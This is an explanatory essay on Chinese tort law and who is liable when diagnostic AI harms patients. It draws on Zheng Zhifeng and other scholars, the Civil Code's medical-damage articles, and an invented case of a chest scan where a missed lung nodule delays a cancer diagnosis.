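# Zheng Zhifeng on civil liability when medical AI harms patients

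## Who is Zheng Zhifeng, and what does Chinese law already say about harm in medical care?

Zheng Zhifeng (郑志峰) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes about who should pay when artificial intelligence causes harm. He works at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing, and his articles list him under both its School of Civil and Commercial Law and its institute for science and technology law. His main text on medicine, "诊疗人工智能的医疗损害责任" (Medical damage liability for diagnostic and treatment AI), appeared in the journal China Legal Science (中国法学) in 2023. He uses "diagnostic and treatment AI" to mean AI that takes part in diagnosing patients or choosing their treatment. Two of his 2024 articles cover AI in general, and both are written with a future Chinese AI Law in mind. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (Zheng, 2024) is about "application liability" (应用责任), meaning liability for harm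 an AI product or service causes once someone puts it to use. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (Zheng, 2024) proposes changes to the law on defective products. Their public abstracts, in Chinese and English, don't mention medicine, so applying their proposals to hospitals requires further argument.

Later writers on medical AI cite the 2023 article. In *人工智能医疗中的法律风险防范*, a January 2025 survey of the legal risks of medical AI, Yang, Wang and colleagues relied on it when they wrote that liability in this field is mainly for either defective medical products or faulty treatment. These two categories follow routes to compensation that Chinese law already offers.

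### The rules in the Civil Code

China has no special statute on liability for AI. Ordinary tort law, contract law and administrative regulation apply instead, according to the China chapter of Chambers' practice guide *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), written by lawyers at the firm Fangda Partners. The central text is Book Seven of the Civil Code, which covers torts and has been in force since 1 January 2021. Wang (2021), in *Book of Tort Liability of Civil Code of China*, translates the title of its sixth chapter (Articles 1218 to 1228) as "Liability for Injury in Medical Treatment", though "medical damage liability" is more literal.

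Chinese tort law has three bases for making someone pay damages. Under fault liability, which is the default, the defendant pays only if shown to have acted carelessly or wrongfully. Under presumed fault, the court assumes the defendant was at fault unless the defendant proves otherwise. Under no-fault liability, even a defendant who took every reasonable precaution may have to pay. Medical law uses all three. Liu (2025), in *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨*, describes fault as the general principle, with presumed fault and no-fault liability as supplements.

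Under Article 1218, the general clause, a medical institution must compensate a patient harmed during diagnosis or treatment if the institution or its staff were at fault. The doctor does not personally owe the patient compensation. Article 1191 lets an employer that has paid compensation recover the money from an employee who acted intentionally or with gross negligence, so a doctor risks having to repay the hospital only in those cases.

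Article 1219 requires medical staff to explain the patient's condition and the measures they propose. For surgery, special examinations and special treatments, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain explicit consent. If they cannot explain these matters to the patient, or it would be unsuitable to do so, they must explain them to close relatives and obtain their consent instead. If staff neglect these duties and harm results, the institution is liable. Although the article does not mention software, the Chambers guide advises institutions to tell patients what AI assistance does and what its risks are, and to obtain the necessary consent before treatment.

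Under Article 1221, a medical institution is liable if its staff failed to give care that matched the medical level of the time and the patient suffered harm as a result. A court must therefore judge a doctor by what medicine could be expected to do at the time of treatment, not by what a later scan revealed. This standard changes as medicine advances, so a missed diagnosis that was excusable ten years ago may be careless now. A 2017 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, which lower courts apply, allows judges to consider the urgency of the case, differences between patients, the local level of medicine and the qualifications of the institution and its staff, so they need not hold a county hospital to the standard of a teaching hospital in Beijing.

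Under Article 1222, the court presumes that a medical institution was at fault if it broke laws, regulations or other rules on diagnosis and treatment, if it hid or refused to hand over medical records that bear on the dispute, or if it lost, forged, altered or unlawfully destroyed them. Article 1225 gives examples of the records a hospital must keep, such as test reports, pathology material and nursing notes, but does not mention the output of a diagnostic program. If a hospital keeps only the report that the doctor signed, the patient may never learn what the software showed, and it is unclear whether the presumption would help.

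Article 1223 covers defective drugs, disinfectant products and medical devices, along with substandard blood. The patient does not have to show that anyone was careless, and may claim against either the producer or the medical institution. An institution that pays can then recover the money from the responsible producer (a right of recourse). A patient can therefore sue a local hospital and leave it to pursue a software company in another province.

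The hospital's liability depends heavily on how the AI system is classified. According to the Chambers guide, a patient can claim directly from the hospital if the system is a medical device. If it is an ordinary product, the hospital is generally not liable for its defects unless it caused them. Much diagnostic software will count as a medical device. Chinese regulators put software that assists medical decisions in Class III, the highest risk class, if it uses what they call a low-maturity algorithm. It is much less clear whether a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on a phone would count as a device.

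Article 1224 lists three situations in which the institution does not pay. In the first, the patient or a close relative refused to cooperate with proper treatment, although the institution still owes a share if it was also at fault. In the second, staff gave reasonable care in an emergency, such as an attempt to save a dying patient. In the third, the condition was difficult to diagnose or treat given the state of medicine at the time, which also limits the duty of care under Article 1221.

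### Who has to prove what

According to the Chambers guide, a patient bringing an ordinary malpractice claim must prove a wrongful act, damage, causation and fault, and fault is the hardest to establish. Under Supreme People's Court rules of evidence that took effect in 2002, the hospital had to prove that it was not at fault and that its care had not caused the harm. In 2010 the Tort Liability Law, the Civil Code's predecessor in this area, returned the burden of proving fault to the patient, except in the situations now covered by Article 1222. Proposals to presume fault when AI is involved would therefore restore something like the 2002 rule in those cases.

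Expert assessment (鉴定) matters so much because few patients can prove medical fault on their own. Under the 2017 interpretation, the patient must provide evidence that they received care at the institution and suffered harm. A patient who has no evidence of fault or causation can apply for an assessment, and the court must allow it. The assessors usually come from a medical association or a licensed forensic institution. They can report on whether the care was faulty, whether the staff met their duty to inform, whether a product was defective and how much each of these contributed to the harm. They may grade the contribution as whole, main, equal, secondary, slight or none, and the grade largely determines how much the hospital pays. Both sides may challenge the report and the judge is not bound by it, but a judge without medical training has little else to rely on.

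The burden of proof falls differently in a claim over a defective device. The patient must show that the hospital used the product, that the patient was harmed and that the product caused the harm, and may again ask for an assessment on causation. A producer or hospital that denies liability must prove that the product was not defective. This rule favours the patient considerably in principle, but it helps less with software because the maker holds the training data, the test results and the program, and the patient's expert may have no evidence to counter the maker's.

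### An illustration: the chest scan

In an invented case, a patient has a chest CT scan at a city hospital. The hospital uses an AI tool, registered as a medical device, that searches such scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. The tool marks the scan as clear. A radiologist looks at the images, agrees and signs the report. A year later, another hospital finds lung cancer. Doctors who re-examine the first scan can see a faint nodule where the tumour now is.

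Tools of this kind are in use, and Yang and colleagues include software that detects lung nodules on CT scans among their examples of AI in Chinese medicine. The patient in the illustration has two possible claims. The first is against the hospital under Articles 1218 and 1221, on the ground that the radiologist's reading fell below the medical level of the time. The second is against the maker or the hospital under Article 1223, on the ground that the tool was defective. In both claims, the harm at issue is the year's delay in treatment, since nobody at the hospital caused the cancer. An assessor would have to estimate how much better the patient would have done with treatment twelve months earlier, which is hard even when no software is involved.

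### Why AI strains these rules

How badly the rules fit depends on how much the AI does on its own. Liu argues that the traditional rules still work when the AI has too little autonomy to affect who is carrying out the diagnosis and what causes the harm, but stop fitting once high autonomy changes how the harm is caused. In his work on product liability, Zheng makes a similar distinction between AI that assists a human and AI that replaces one, and ties it to whether the machine's behaviour or the user's caused the harm. The chest-scan tool assists a human. According to the Chambers guide, so does most clinical AI in China, and responsibility therefore typically stays with the human user.

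Even there, an error can occur without anyone being careless. A detection tool learns statistical patterns from past scans, and it will miss some nodules however well it is built. That may be what happened to the patient in the illustration. If the radiologist's agreement was also reasonable, the patient gets nothing under Article 1221, and can recover under Article 1223 only if a miss of this sort counts as a defect. The same gap exists without AI, since careful radiologists also overlook cancers and their patients go uncompensated. But a flaw in a widely sold program can recur in every hospital that runs it, rather than affecting only one radiologist's patients.

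Yang and colleagues doubt that the usual answer, having the doctor check the machine, can work as described. They write that if doctors verify every output, the efficiency gain largely disappears, and the checking may increase doctors' workload and the risk of misjudgement. In practice, the tool then tends to displace the judgement it is meant to support. They add that several people may contribute to one injury, such as a developer who overlooked something and a doctor who misused the result. A claim that must first identify the party at fault suits such a case poorly.

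The sources disagree about how opaque medical AI is. Yang and colleagues hold that when an algorithm's workings are hidden, both developers and users may find it hard to tell whether the AI caused an injury. The Chambers guide says diagnostic AI is "not yet a 'black box'", because its underlying logic can always be examined. That seems too generous for systems that learn from images. The maker can open the program and run the scan through it again, but the result is a calculation over a very large number of learned values, which an assessor cannot readily compare with the reasoning of a competent doctor. The guide also reports that regulators often encourage visual aids such as heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Heatmaps help a doctor check a suspicious spot but are much less useful when the tool has reported finding nothing.

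Medical AI can also change after a hospital has bought it. Zhang (2026), in *诊断辅助人工智能应用情境下医疗损害责任认定*, lists this "dynamic evolution", along with autonomous decision-making and opacity, among the features that make the then-current medical level hard to apply. Zheng wants courts to consider self-learning and upgrades when they decide whether an AI product is unreasonably dangerous. Chinese device regulation narrows the problem. According to the Chambers guide, a registered device may not keep learning from patients in clinical use without separate approval, so the developer must switch that function off or confine it to research. Before deploying what the system has learned, the developer must validate the change and have the registration modified. The chest-scan tool would therefore change only through a series of approved versions. By the time the patient sues, the hospital may have replaced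 the version that read the scan, and an assessor can test the old one only if somebody has kept it.

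## When is a doctor or hospital at fault for following or ignoring an AI?

In his 2023 article, Zheng leaves the decision about an AI's output to the doctor. Liu Xieci and Zhang Biyu (2024), in *人工智能辅助医疗侵权的归责困境与消解*, quote his view that medical staff not only may but should use their own discretion over whether to use the AI and how to treat its conclusion. He argues that this discretion would not stop patients from benefiting from AI in narrow fields where it may do better than doctors, such as common diseases, and that a doctor and a machine together may be a better choice than the machine alone.

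Liu and Zhang also cite Zheng for the view that a doctor is very likely negligent if a patient is harmed because the doctor refused even to consider a new treatment proposed by an AI and stuck rigidly to the old one to avoid later blame. A doctor may therefore reject the AI's proposal, but only after considering it. Zheng expects courts to find these cases hard. He thinks the doctor's independence will inevitably conflict with the machine's supporting role. Carelessness is also harder to establish because the software is opaque and it is difficult for doctors to reassess the machine's conclusion, a step called "re-judgement" (再判断).

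Zheng's argument about common diseases concerns the AI's accuracy rather than its autonomy, so it leaves open whether a doctor may check a more autonomous system less closely.

Chinese regulation supports his starting point. In February 2017, the then national health commission issued a technical standard that allows AI only to assist and inform a diagnosis and requires a qualified clinician to make the final one. The device regulator's 2021 approval of software that detects lung nodules on CT scans limits its use to trained, qualified doctors and bars them from relying on it as the sole basis for a clinical decision. Neither document specifies how carefully the doctor must look.

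Liu and Zhang try to fill that gap with the "reasonable doctor", meaning a doctor in the same or a similar specialty and circumstances. In diagnosis, this doctor checks whether the machine is right. In treatment, where several options may be acceptable, the doctor compares all the feasible ones, whether a person or the machine proposed them. If an output looks abnormal or goes beyond current medicine, the doctor should consult recent authoritative literature and weigh the new approach against the established one. The doctor is responsible for whichever approach they choose. But if a patient is critically ill and established treatment is failing, adopting the AI's proposal after weighing it is not negligent, even if it turns out badly. Liu and Zhang concede that all this takes time and money, but think it is worthwhile.

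### Two later accounts of fault

Zhang Xiaomei would treat the use of diagnostic-support AI as a "new therapy". Its use would then be lawful, but its output would not define the "then-current medical level" against which care is measured. That level will change as the technology spreads. Fault would depend mainly on whether the doctor met a duty of prudent re-judgement. A court would look more at how the doctor used the tool and verified its result than at whether the final answer was correct.

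Li (2026), in *Legal Form of Human-Machine Collaboration and Identification of Negligence*, divides practice into two stages. In AI-assisted care, the software is legally much like any other device. Doctors must not rely on it too heavily, and must analyse the rest of the clinical material and still do the work they would have done without it. Li reserves the second stage, AI-led care, for AI that has a significant and comprehensive advantage over human doctors and is suitable enough for clinical use. Doctors should then normally pass on and carry out the AI's decision. They may reject or change it only through a careful procedure and for sufficient reasons, and should call in other experts if the decision contains an obvious error or omission or carries some other serious risk.

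Zheng keeps the doctor's discretion even in fields where the AI performs better, while Li's second stage would remove most of it once the AI's advantage is broad enough. The disagreement is partly empirical. If trials showed that doctors who second-guess a very accurate system make its results worse, Zheng's argument that doctor and AI may do better together would be much weaker. His claim that doctors should exercise judgement could still rest on other grounds, such as the patient's wish to have a person answer for the decision.

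### Following a wrong output

In the original version of the chest-scan case, the tool marks the scan as clear and the radiologist agrees. Under the Civil Code, the court asks whether a competent radiologist in that kind of hospital would have seen the nodule. If so, the tool's mistake is no excuse. China has no "safe harbour" for doctors who used AI, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), and the institution must still review and verify the system independently. If most competent radiologists would have missed the nodule too, the tool's mistake does not by itself prove fault.

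Zhang Xiaomei's test focuses on whether the doctor re-judged the AI's result, which this question can miss. Suppose one radiologist studies the images for several minutes and overlooks the nodule, while another signs after ten seconds because the tool found nothing. Both reports contain the same error, but only the second radiologist has plainly failed to re-judge. The second patient still has to prove that this failure delayed the diagnosis. If a careful reading would probably have missed the nodule too, the ten-second reading was careless but did not cause the delay. The patient can also prove how long the radiologist looked only if the hospital's viewing system recorded it and the hospital kept the record, so a legal duty about process does little for patients without such logs.

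For AI-assisted care, Li reaches a similar result more simply. The radiologist must read the scan as if the tool were not there, and then take its output into account. This rule is easy to apply because an assessor already knows what an unaided reading involves. It also means the tool can supplement the radiologist's own reading but not replace it.

In AI-led care, the same patient would probably lose a claim based on the radiologist's fault. Li would expect the radiologist to pass on the "clear" result unless something was obviously wrong, and a nodule that doctors could see only on re-examination is hardly obvious. A false "clear" also has no suspicious mark to prompt a second look, so the radiologist can find an omission only by reading the scan, which AI-led care was supposed to make unnecessary. Li does not explain in the abstract how much checking the duty to notice obvious omissions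 would still require.

The approval terms for lung-nodule software currently rule out this form of care. A hospital that let such a tool issue final reports alone would also breach the 2017 standard, and a court could then presume fault under Article 1222. But AI-led reading of chest images is plausible. Chen and Wang (2024) report in *人工智能医疗监管与治理创新* that most regulators require a doctor to sign off on an automated reading, but the World Health Organization has suggested using AI independently to diagnose tuberculosis.

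### Overriding a right output

Suppose the tool marks the faint nodule, but the radiologist decides that it is a blood vessel and dismisses the mark. A year later the patient has cancer. The tool turned out to be right, but that alone does not show that the radiologist was negligent. Under the Civil Code, the test is whether a competent radiologist could reasonably have taken the spot for a vessel at the time. Zheng's insistence on doctors' discretion also supports judging the decision this way, provided the radiologist actually considered the mark.

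Liu and Zhang worry that courts will gradually adopt a harsher rule. Once an AI is statistically more accurate than doctors, a court might find a doctor negligent whenever they rejected its answer and the patient came to harm, unless they could prove that following it would have caused worse harm. Doctors would then learn to accept whatever the AI proposed. In chest imaging, they would send patients with harmless spots for further scans and biopsies, because a needless biopsy is easier to defend than a missed cancer. In Zheng's example, the same wish to avoid blame leads a doctor to ignore the AI and keep to the old treatment.

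Zhang Xiaomei refuses to equate the AI's output with the then-current medical level, which excludes the harsher rule. The radiologist would have to show that they had actually checked the mark, perhaps by comparing neighbouring slices or an earlier scan. A short note explaining why they dismissed it would be good evidence, and hospitals could reasonably require one whether or not the law does.

While the tool only assists, Li would treat the radiologist much as Zhang Xiaomei does. In AI-led care, a radiologist who dismissed the mark on their own and without recording a reason could be at fault for how they dismissed it, even if many colleagues would also have dismissed it. This rule is defensible only if the AI is better at this exact task in patients like this one. Li rightly sets a high bar by requiring a "comprehensive" advantage. A program that finds nodules very well may lack information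 about the patient's fever, recent infection or earlier surgery, any of which could explain a shadow on the lung.

### Leaving the tool unused

In the third version, the hospital owns the tool but the radiologist reads the scan without opening it. Zheng expressly gives doctors discretion over whether to use AI. His example of likely negligence is a doctor who has the AI's proposal and refuses to consider it, so it does not show that he would find a doctor negligent for never asking for one.

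The Civil Code leaves room for such a claim, because ordinary tools have become part of the then-current medical level before. Few people today would excuse a hospital that had a scanner but diagnosed a suspected stroke without using it. Wu (2022), in *人工智慧醫療傷害之損害賠償責任*, expects Taiwan's courts to raise the standard of care as AI gives doctors easier access to medical information. Zhang Xiaomei's account allows for the same change in mainland law, since it lets doctors use a new therapy at first but doesn't require them to until the standard of care includes it.

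There is now good evidence that AI helps in another field, breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it. False alarms did not increase. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

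On these figures, the two radiologists would miss the cancer in about 26 of every 100 women who have it, and radiologists with AI would miss it in about 20. That difference is substantial for a screening programme but less decisive for any one patient. If AI-supported reading would also have found every cancer that the two radiologists found, it would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of finding a cancer they missed. Chinese assessors can grade a partial contribution to harm, so a patient whose cancer was missed might receive some compensation, but it would be hard to say that the failure to use AI was the main reason for the delayed diagnosis.

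The trial's results also may not apply to a Chinese chest scan, because it tested a different organ, in a screening programme, against two radiologists rather than one. A lung-nodule tool might help more or less than the tool in the trial did. The trial compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not, so it supports Zheng's hope that doctors with AI will do better than doctors without it, but it does not settle his comparison with AI alone. It does not support Li's second stage at all. A court judging a scan from 2024 also cannot hold the radiologist to evidence that appeared in 2026.

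A claim for failure to use AI would be weak against a small hospital that had never bought the tool, because courts may take the local level of medicine into account. It would be much stronger if the hospital had the tool, its procedures required radiologists to run it, comparable hospitals did so routinely, and the radiologist skipped it without a reason. Even then, the fault would be departing from established practice, and the patient would need evidence that the tool would have found the nodule.

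### What the hospital itself must do

Under Article 1218, a hospital can also be liable for choosing or running a tool badly, even when the doctor who used it was careful. Liu and Zhang cite Zheng only on points about doctors. On hospital management they rely on Li and Shi's 2019 article, *Application and Adjustment of Medical Damage Liability Rules*, which predicted that "AI decision-making + doctor reviewing" would become regular practice. The organisational failures they draw from it are a lack of regular staff training, out-of-date system data and poor maintenance.

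Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed list in *医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识*, an expert consensus on how hospitals should deploy DeepSeek, a Chinese family of large language models. They warn that the model can hallucinate (produce false statements that look plausible), and want qualified staff to confirm prescriptions, treatment plans, final medical records and reports. Specialists from nearly 30 institutions, mostly large hospitals, contributed to the consensus, and the discussion panel also included people from a medical imaging company, JD Health and Lenovo.

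Under the consensus, a hospital should test the model on real data covering a range of illnesses and patient groups, and set performance thresholds that the model must meet, before using the system on patients. Staff should study how the system works, practise on simulated cases and pass written and practical exams. An ethics committee should look for bias, such as a model missing more disease in one group because its training data included too few patients from that group. Once the system is running, the hospital should regularly compare its diagnoses with a reliable reference, such as pathology results or an expert panel's conclusions. A sustained fall in accuracy should trigger an alert and a review. If the system fails and there is no backup, radiologists should go back to reading scans without it.

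The consensus is not legislation, and ignoring it would probably not trigger the presumption of fault by itself. An assessor could still use it as evidence of what a well-run hospital does. A hospital also needs to be careful when following its advice on adapting the model to local patients if the model is a registered diagnostic device, since changes to such a device may need regulatory approval.

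In the chest-scan case, suppose the supplier installs an approved update and the tool starts to miss small nodules on images from the hospital's older scanner. Radiologists complain, but nobody compares the tool's results with later diagnoses. The patient could argue that the hospital was at fault for failing to supervise the tool, without having to show that the radiologist was careless. The strength of this argument would depend on when the complaints began and whether a reasonable check would have revealed the problem before the patient's scan.

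These duties grow more important as doctors check less themselves. Wu expects liability for wrong medical decisions to narrow as AI improves, while doctors and institutions take on duties to evaluate and validate the software. The same would have to happen under Li's AI-led care. If a radiologist is legally required to follow the AI, someone must first have established that it is reliable enough to follow, and the hospital is best placed to do this for its own scanners and patients.

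### What patients must be told

On informed consent, Liu and Zhang again draw on Li's work rather than Zheng's. They favour judging disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know, and would let patients ask for alternatives to an AI-generated plan.

Chi Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, distinguishes the general duty to explain under Article 1219 from the special duty, which also requires explicit consent. Under administrative rules, the special duty covers examinations and treatments that carry certain risks, are dangerous because of the patient's constitution or condition, are experimental, or may be very expensive. Software that reads an existing scan adds no physical risk and may cost the patient nothing. On the text of the law, a registered lung-nodule tool that a radiologist checks therefore seems to fall under the general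 duty. Zhang Xiaomei's label of "new therapy" could bring it under the special duty, which would require explicit consent for routine software.

In *On the Triggering Condition and Connecting Mechanism of Doctor's Informing Obligation* (2023), Li argues that doctors must tell patients about the AI if its output will significantly affect the patient and the doctors are not "meaningfully involved", either because they cannot supervise it or because they do not take proper steps to do so. To make this rule workable, Li ties it to the classes of medical device. Class I devices never trigger the duty, Class II devices normally do not, and Class III devices always do.

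The shortcut fits the chest-scan case badly. Such diagnostic software is often in Class III, so the hospital would have to disclose it. But a radiologist who reads the whole scan is meaningfully involved, so Li's first condition would not require disclosure. A fixed rule is easier for hospitals to follow than asking how closely each doctor checked, and telling patients too much does less harm than not telling them that a machine made the decision. Still, hospitals would give patients the same notice whether their doctors checked everything or nothing.

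Chi Zhang instead ties disclosure to the AI's role, in four levels: tool, advisor, collaborator and autonomous system. With an advisor, the level closest to the chest-scan tool, the doctor reviews the output and makes the final decision. With a collaborator, the doctor explains the AI's reasoning and guides the patient, who makes the decision. An autonomous system would need the patient's special authorisation, and the doctor would have to check beforehand that it suited the patient, take over if it behaved abnormally, and review its logs afterwards. At the two higher levels, Chi Zhang would shift much of the responsibility to patients who had received a proper explanation. This relies too heavily on consent, because a patient can accept that a careful system will sometimes fail but can hardly judge whether the hospital tested it properly.

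Liu Ruishuang argues that doctors cannot realistically explain an AI in full, and that the law should not require them to, because the algorithms are opaque, the training data is vast and may contain sampling bias, and doctors themselves have limited knowledge of AI. These are good reasons not to require doctors to explain how neural networks work. But a doctor can still tell a patient that software helped read the scan, that it can miss cancers, and whether a radiologist has looked at the images independently.

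Courts already treat poor disclosure as a fault separate from poor treatment. Chi Zhang describes a patient whose eyelid drooped after surgeons removed a fatty lump in 1999. The treatment was appropriate, but the court faulted the hospital because its record of the discussion before surgery did not clearly mention the risk of a ruptured eyelid muscle. The patient had lost the chance to refuse the operation.

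The chest-scan patient would find it harder to show a comparable loss, because few people would refuse a free extra check by software. But if the hospital had disclosed that nobody would read the images closely after the tool cleared them, the patient might well have asked for a second reading.

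## When must the maker of a medical AI pay?

The chest-scan patient can also claim against the company that made the tool. This claim depends on whether the software is a product, whether it was defective and whether the defect delayed the diagnosis, not on how carefully the radiologist looked. Even if all three are true, the maker may have a defence.

### A tool or a legal person?

Zheng leaves the decision to the doctor, so he does not treat diagnostic AI as a kind of doctor. In his 2024 article on product liability, he adds that software can be a product without a physical form, and that AI products must be distinguished from AI services type by type.

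Liu and Zhang classify medical AI as a medical device, because China's device regulation covers computer software and the official device catalogue lists programs that process diagnostic images.

Zheng has also translated a book by John Frank Weaver, an American lawyer who would give some AI legal personality. A Chinese law journal published an extract as *人工智能机器人的法律责任* (Weaver, 2019). Weaver argues that people who use AI to improve their own performance, as surgeons do, must supervise it and are liable if they supervise badly. In Weaver's view, the maker or seller is liable for a defect. Weaver would hold the AI itself liable only if no person or company is responsible.

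Weaver's medical example is an AI surgeon removing a gallbladder. An artery bursts, and no examination could have shown that it was weak. The AI repairs it and stops the operation, with the supervising doctor's agreement. The patient survives but spends two more weeks in hospital and needs a second operation. Weaver would compensate this patient from compulsory insurance on the machine or from an industry reserve fund. The patient would have to prove only the harm and that the AI caused it, and in return would accept a smaller sum, as in workers' compensation.

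Under Chinese law, this patient would probably get nothing, since nobody was at fault and nothing was defective. Weaver's fund would fill that gap, but a legislature could create the fund without making software a legal person. Owners and makers would still pay for it through premiums or a charge on each sale, as Weaver accepts, and the main benefit to them is a predictable cost. Calling the AI liable here is also odd, because it saved the patient's life and a human surgeon who did the same would owe nothing.

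In *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, Ning and Li (2020) reject legal personality for AI. They would keep AI within product law and make its designers liable even when they are not at fault. Zheng's translation does not show that he agrees with Weaver. His article on application liability considers developers, providers and users, all of whom are people or organisations.

### Is it a product, and whose?

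China's Product Quality Law covers goods processed or manufactured for sale. A CT scanner qualifies, and so would a detection program built into it. But if a hospital sends its scans to a company's server and receives marked images in return, the company could argue that it sold a service rather than a product.

Zheng does not think an AI needs a physical form to count as a product. He also thinks the information an AI puts out could itself be a product, so the false "clear" result might count as one even if the hospital never held a copy of the program. A company whose own radiologists read the scans with AI assistance would look more like a service provider. This distinction matters less for the chest-scan tool, because Article 1223 explicitly covers medical devices and the tool is registered as one.

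The patient must also identify the producer. One company may have trained the model and another built it into the hospital's imaging system. Liu and Zhang would count both as producers, reasoning that the software designer has the most control over the risk and earns the most from it. They would include importers too, because a patient can hardly sue a foreign manufacturer abroad.

### What makes a detection tool defective?

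A product is defective under Chinese law if it is unreasonably dangerous or fails a mandatory safety standard. Zheng wants technical standards to address the new safety needs of AI. To judge whether a product is unreasonably dangerous, he would have courts consider its self-learning, its updates, its instructions and the effect of other products.

In the chest-scan case, the instructions might exclude nodules below a certain size. If the missed nodule was smaller, the tool did what the maker promised. "Other products" could include the scanner, since a tool trained on sharp images may fail on blurred ones. An update before this scan could have made the tool worse than it was when the hospital bought it.

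Liu and Zhang divide defects into three familiar types. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design, such as a faulty installation that makes the tool skip the last slices of every scan. A warning defect would arise if the maker knew the tool often missed nodules beside blood vessels but did not tell the hospital. The maker owes this warning to the hospital rather than the patient, who never operates the tool.

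Design defects are the hardest to show. A tool may work exactly as its makers intended and still miss too many cancers. According to Liu and Zhang, American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost.

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, propose a "rational algorithm" standard, modelled on the reasonable person of negligence law. Under this standard, a diagnostic AI would be defective if it performed worse than society can reasonably expect of such an algorithm. Their example is a system that often misses obvious lesions, although they admit that such a system should never reach the market. They also doubt that courts can find suitable algorithms for comparison.

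That doubt seems too strong for lung nodules. An assessor can run the tool and its competitors on the same old scans, from patients whose later tests showed whether they had cancer. One missed nodule would prove little, because every tool misses some. But if the tool missed nodules at a much higher rate than comparable tools on the kind of scan this patient had, that would be good evidence of a defect.

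Wang and Zhou's fallback is less satisfactory. Where a court cannot judge the product's performance, they would ask whether the developer took proper care with its data, choice of model, warnings and monitoring after release, and would treat failure in these duties as proof of a defect. This gives courts something concrete to examine, but it brings fault back into a form of liability that is supposed to cover dangerous products even when the company was careful.

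### Did the defect cause the delay?

Suppose, using invented figures, that the tool misses 30 of every 100 nodules on images from older scanners, while a comparable tool misses 10. If the comparable tool finds every nodule that the first one finds, it would also have caught 20 of the 30 that the first one missed. There is therefore a two-in-three chance that the defect harmed the patient, rather than the unavoidable limits of such tools. If radiologists act on only nine in ten correct marks, the chance falls to 60%.

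Chinese civil courts ordinarily require a high degree of probability, so 60% may not be enough. Liu and Zhang would accept the weight of the evidence in claims against hospitals when patients cannot reasonably prove causation. Zheng proposes presuming causation in AI product claims, so the maker would have to show that the miss would have happened anyway. This is fair in the chest-scan case because the maker has the test data and can rerun the scan. How much the patient had to prove first would matter a great deal, because a presumption that applied after every missed cancer would require makers to pay for cancers that no tool could have found.

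The maker will argue that the radiologist, who looked at the images and signed the report, was the real cause of the delay. Zheng's distinction between assisting and replacing AI matters here. If the tool had issued the report alone, the maker would have no radiologist to blame. With an assisting tool, the maker's liability depends on what the radiologist did. If the radiologist relied on the tool in an ordinary way, the maker should not escape liability, because it sold the tool for that purpose. It might escape liability if the radiologist ignored a clear warning that the tool did not work on older scanners.

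Liu and Zhang would protect the patient further. They would still treat the defect as a cause of the harm if a doctor makes a mistake while using the AI in good faith and with normal professional skill.

A Chinese case involving the da Vinci surgical robot shows that a court may decide liability without considering the product. Liu and Zhang describe a patient, Chen Ningqing, who had part of a kidney removed at Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital. Bleeding followed, and the surgeons removed the whole kidney without telling Chen beforehand. An investigation found that a needle had pierced a blood vessel during stitching. On appeal in 2017, the court held the hospital liable for only 30% of the loss because it regarded the patient's disease as the main cause.

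Liu and Zhang complain that the court did not examine the robot for defects and left 70% of the loss uncompensated. They are right that a court should check the equipment when there is reason to suspect it, but they go too far in calling the robot's own problems a key cause. A surgeon controls the da Vinci robot, and a pierced vessel is not by itself evidence that the machine was faulty. A product claim also would not have recovered the part of the loss that the disease caused.

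Even a patient who suspects the machine may not find an expert whom the court will accept. Weaver describes an American case in which a da Vinci robot displayed error messages during prostate surgery in 2005 and the surgeons finished without it. The patient, Roland Mracek, blamed the malfunction for his later injuries. The courts ruled for the maker, Intuitive Surgical, because Mracek could not prove that a defect had caused his injuries. The trial court rejected his expert, a doctor who had performed many robotic operations, for lack of technical knowledge. Intuitive had almost no competitors, so few people outside the company knew the machine well enough to testify against it.

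China's rules help patients more, because the maker must prove that the product was not defective. Liu and Zhang would also presume a hospital at fault if it withheld the AI's code, training data or accuracy records. Hospitals will often have the accuracy records but seldom the code, so a duty to disclose the code would be more useful if it applied to the maker.

### The maker's defences

Under the Product Quality Law, a producer can escape liability by proving that the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation. Zheng calls this the later-defect defence and wants courts to take updates and self-learning into account when they apply it. Otherwise, if an update made a tool miss small nodules, the maker could escape liability by showing that the tool worked well when the hospital bought it. Courts could prevent this by treating each update as a new release. The defence would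 still protect a maker whose tool became unreliable because the hospital altered it.

The development-risk defence applies if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Zheng disagrees with Hu Yuancong, a university colleague, about this defence. Hu (2020), in *人工智能产品发展风险抗辩制度的理论冲突与平衡协调*, considers it essential for AI products, but says the law must balance encouraging the industry against controlling its products. Zheng would restrict the defence by distinguishing AI systems by risk and requiring makers to keep monitoring their products after release.

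The case for the defence is that companies can't insure against or price a danger that nobody could discover, and useful tools may never appear if their makers have to pay for such dangers. The case for restricting it is that the patient couldn't discover the danger either, and the maker can spread the cost over every sale. With medical AI, the defence could also apply far more widely than intended, because often nobody can explain why a model misses a particular nodule. If an unexplained miss counted as an undiscoverable defect, makers would have a defence to almost every claim.

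Courts can avoid this by asking whether testing could have revealed that the tool failed, even if nobody could say why. Any test that included scans from older scanners would have revealed the poor results on them, so the defence should fail. The defence would be stronger for a rare kind of nodule that was unknown to medicine when the tool went on sale. Zheng's monitoring duty also limits how long the defence lasts. Once several hospitals have reported missed cancers, the maker should investigate and warn the others. It should not be able to rely on its ignorance at launch for scans that the tool analyses after those reports.

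### Who pays first, and who pays in the end?

Article 1223 lets the patient collect compensation before the hospital and the maker settle which of them must bear the loss. Suppose the court sets compensation at 500,000 yuan for a delay caused entirely by a defect in the tool. The patient can collect all of it from the hospital, even if the radiologist was careful. The hospital can then recover that amount from the maker.

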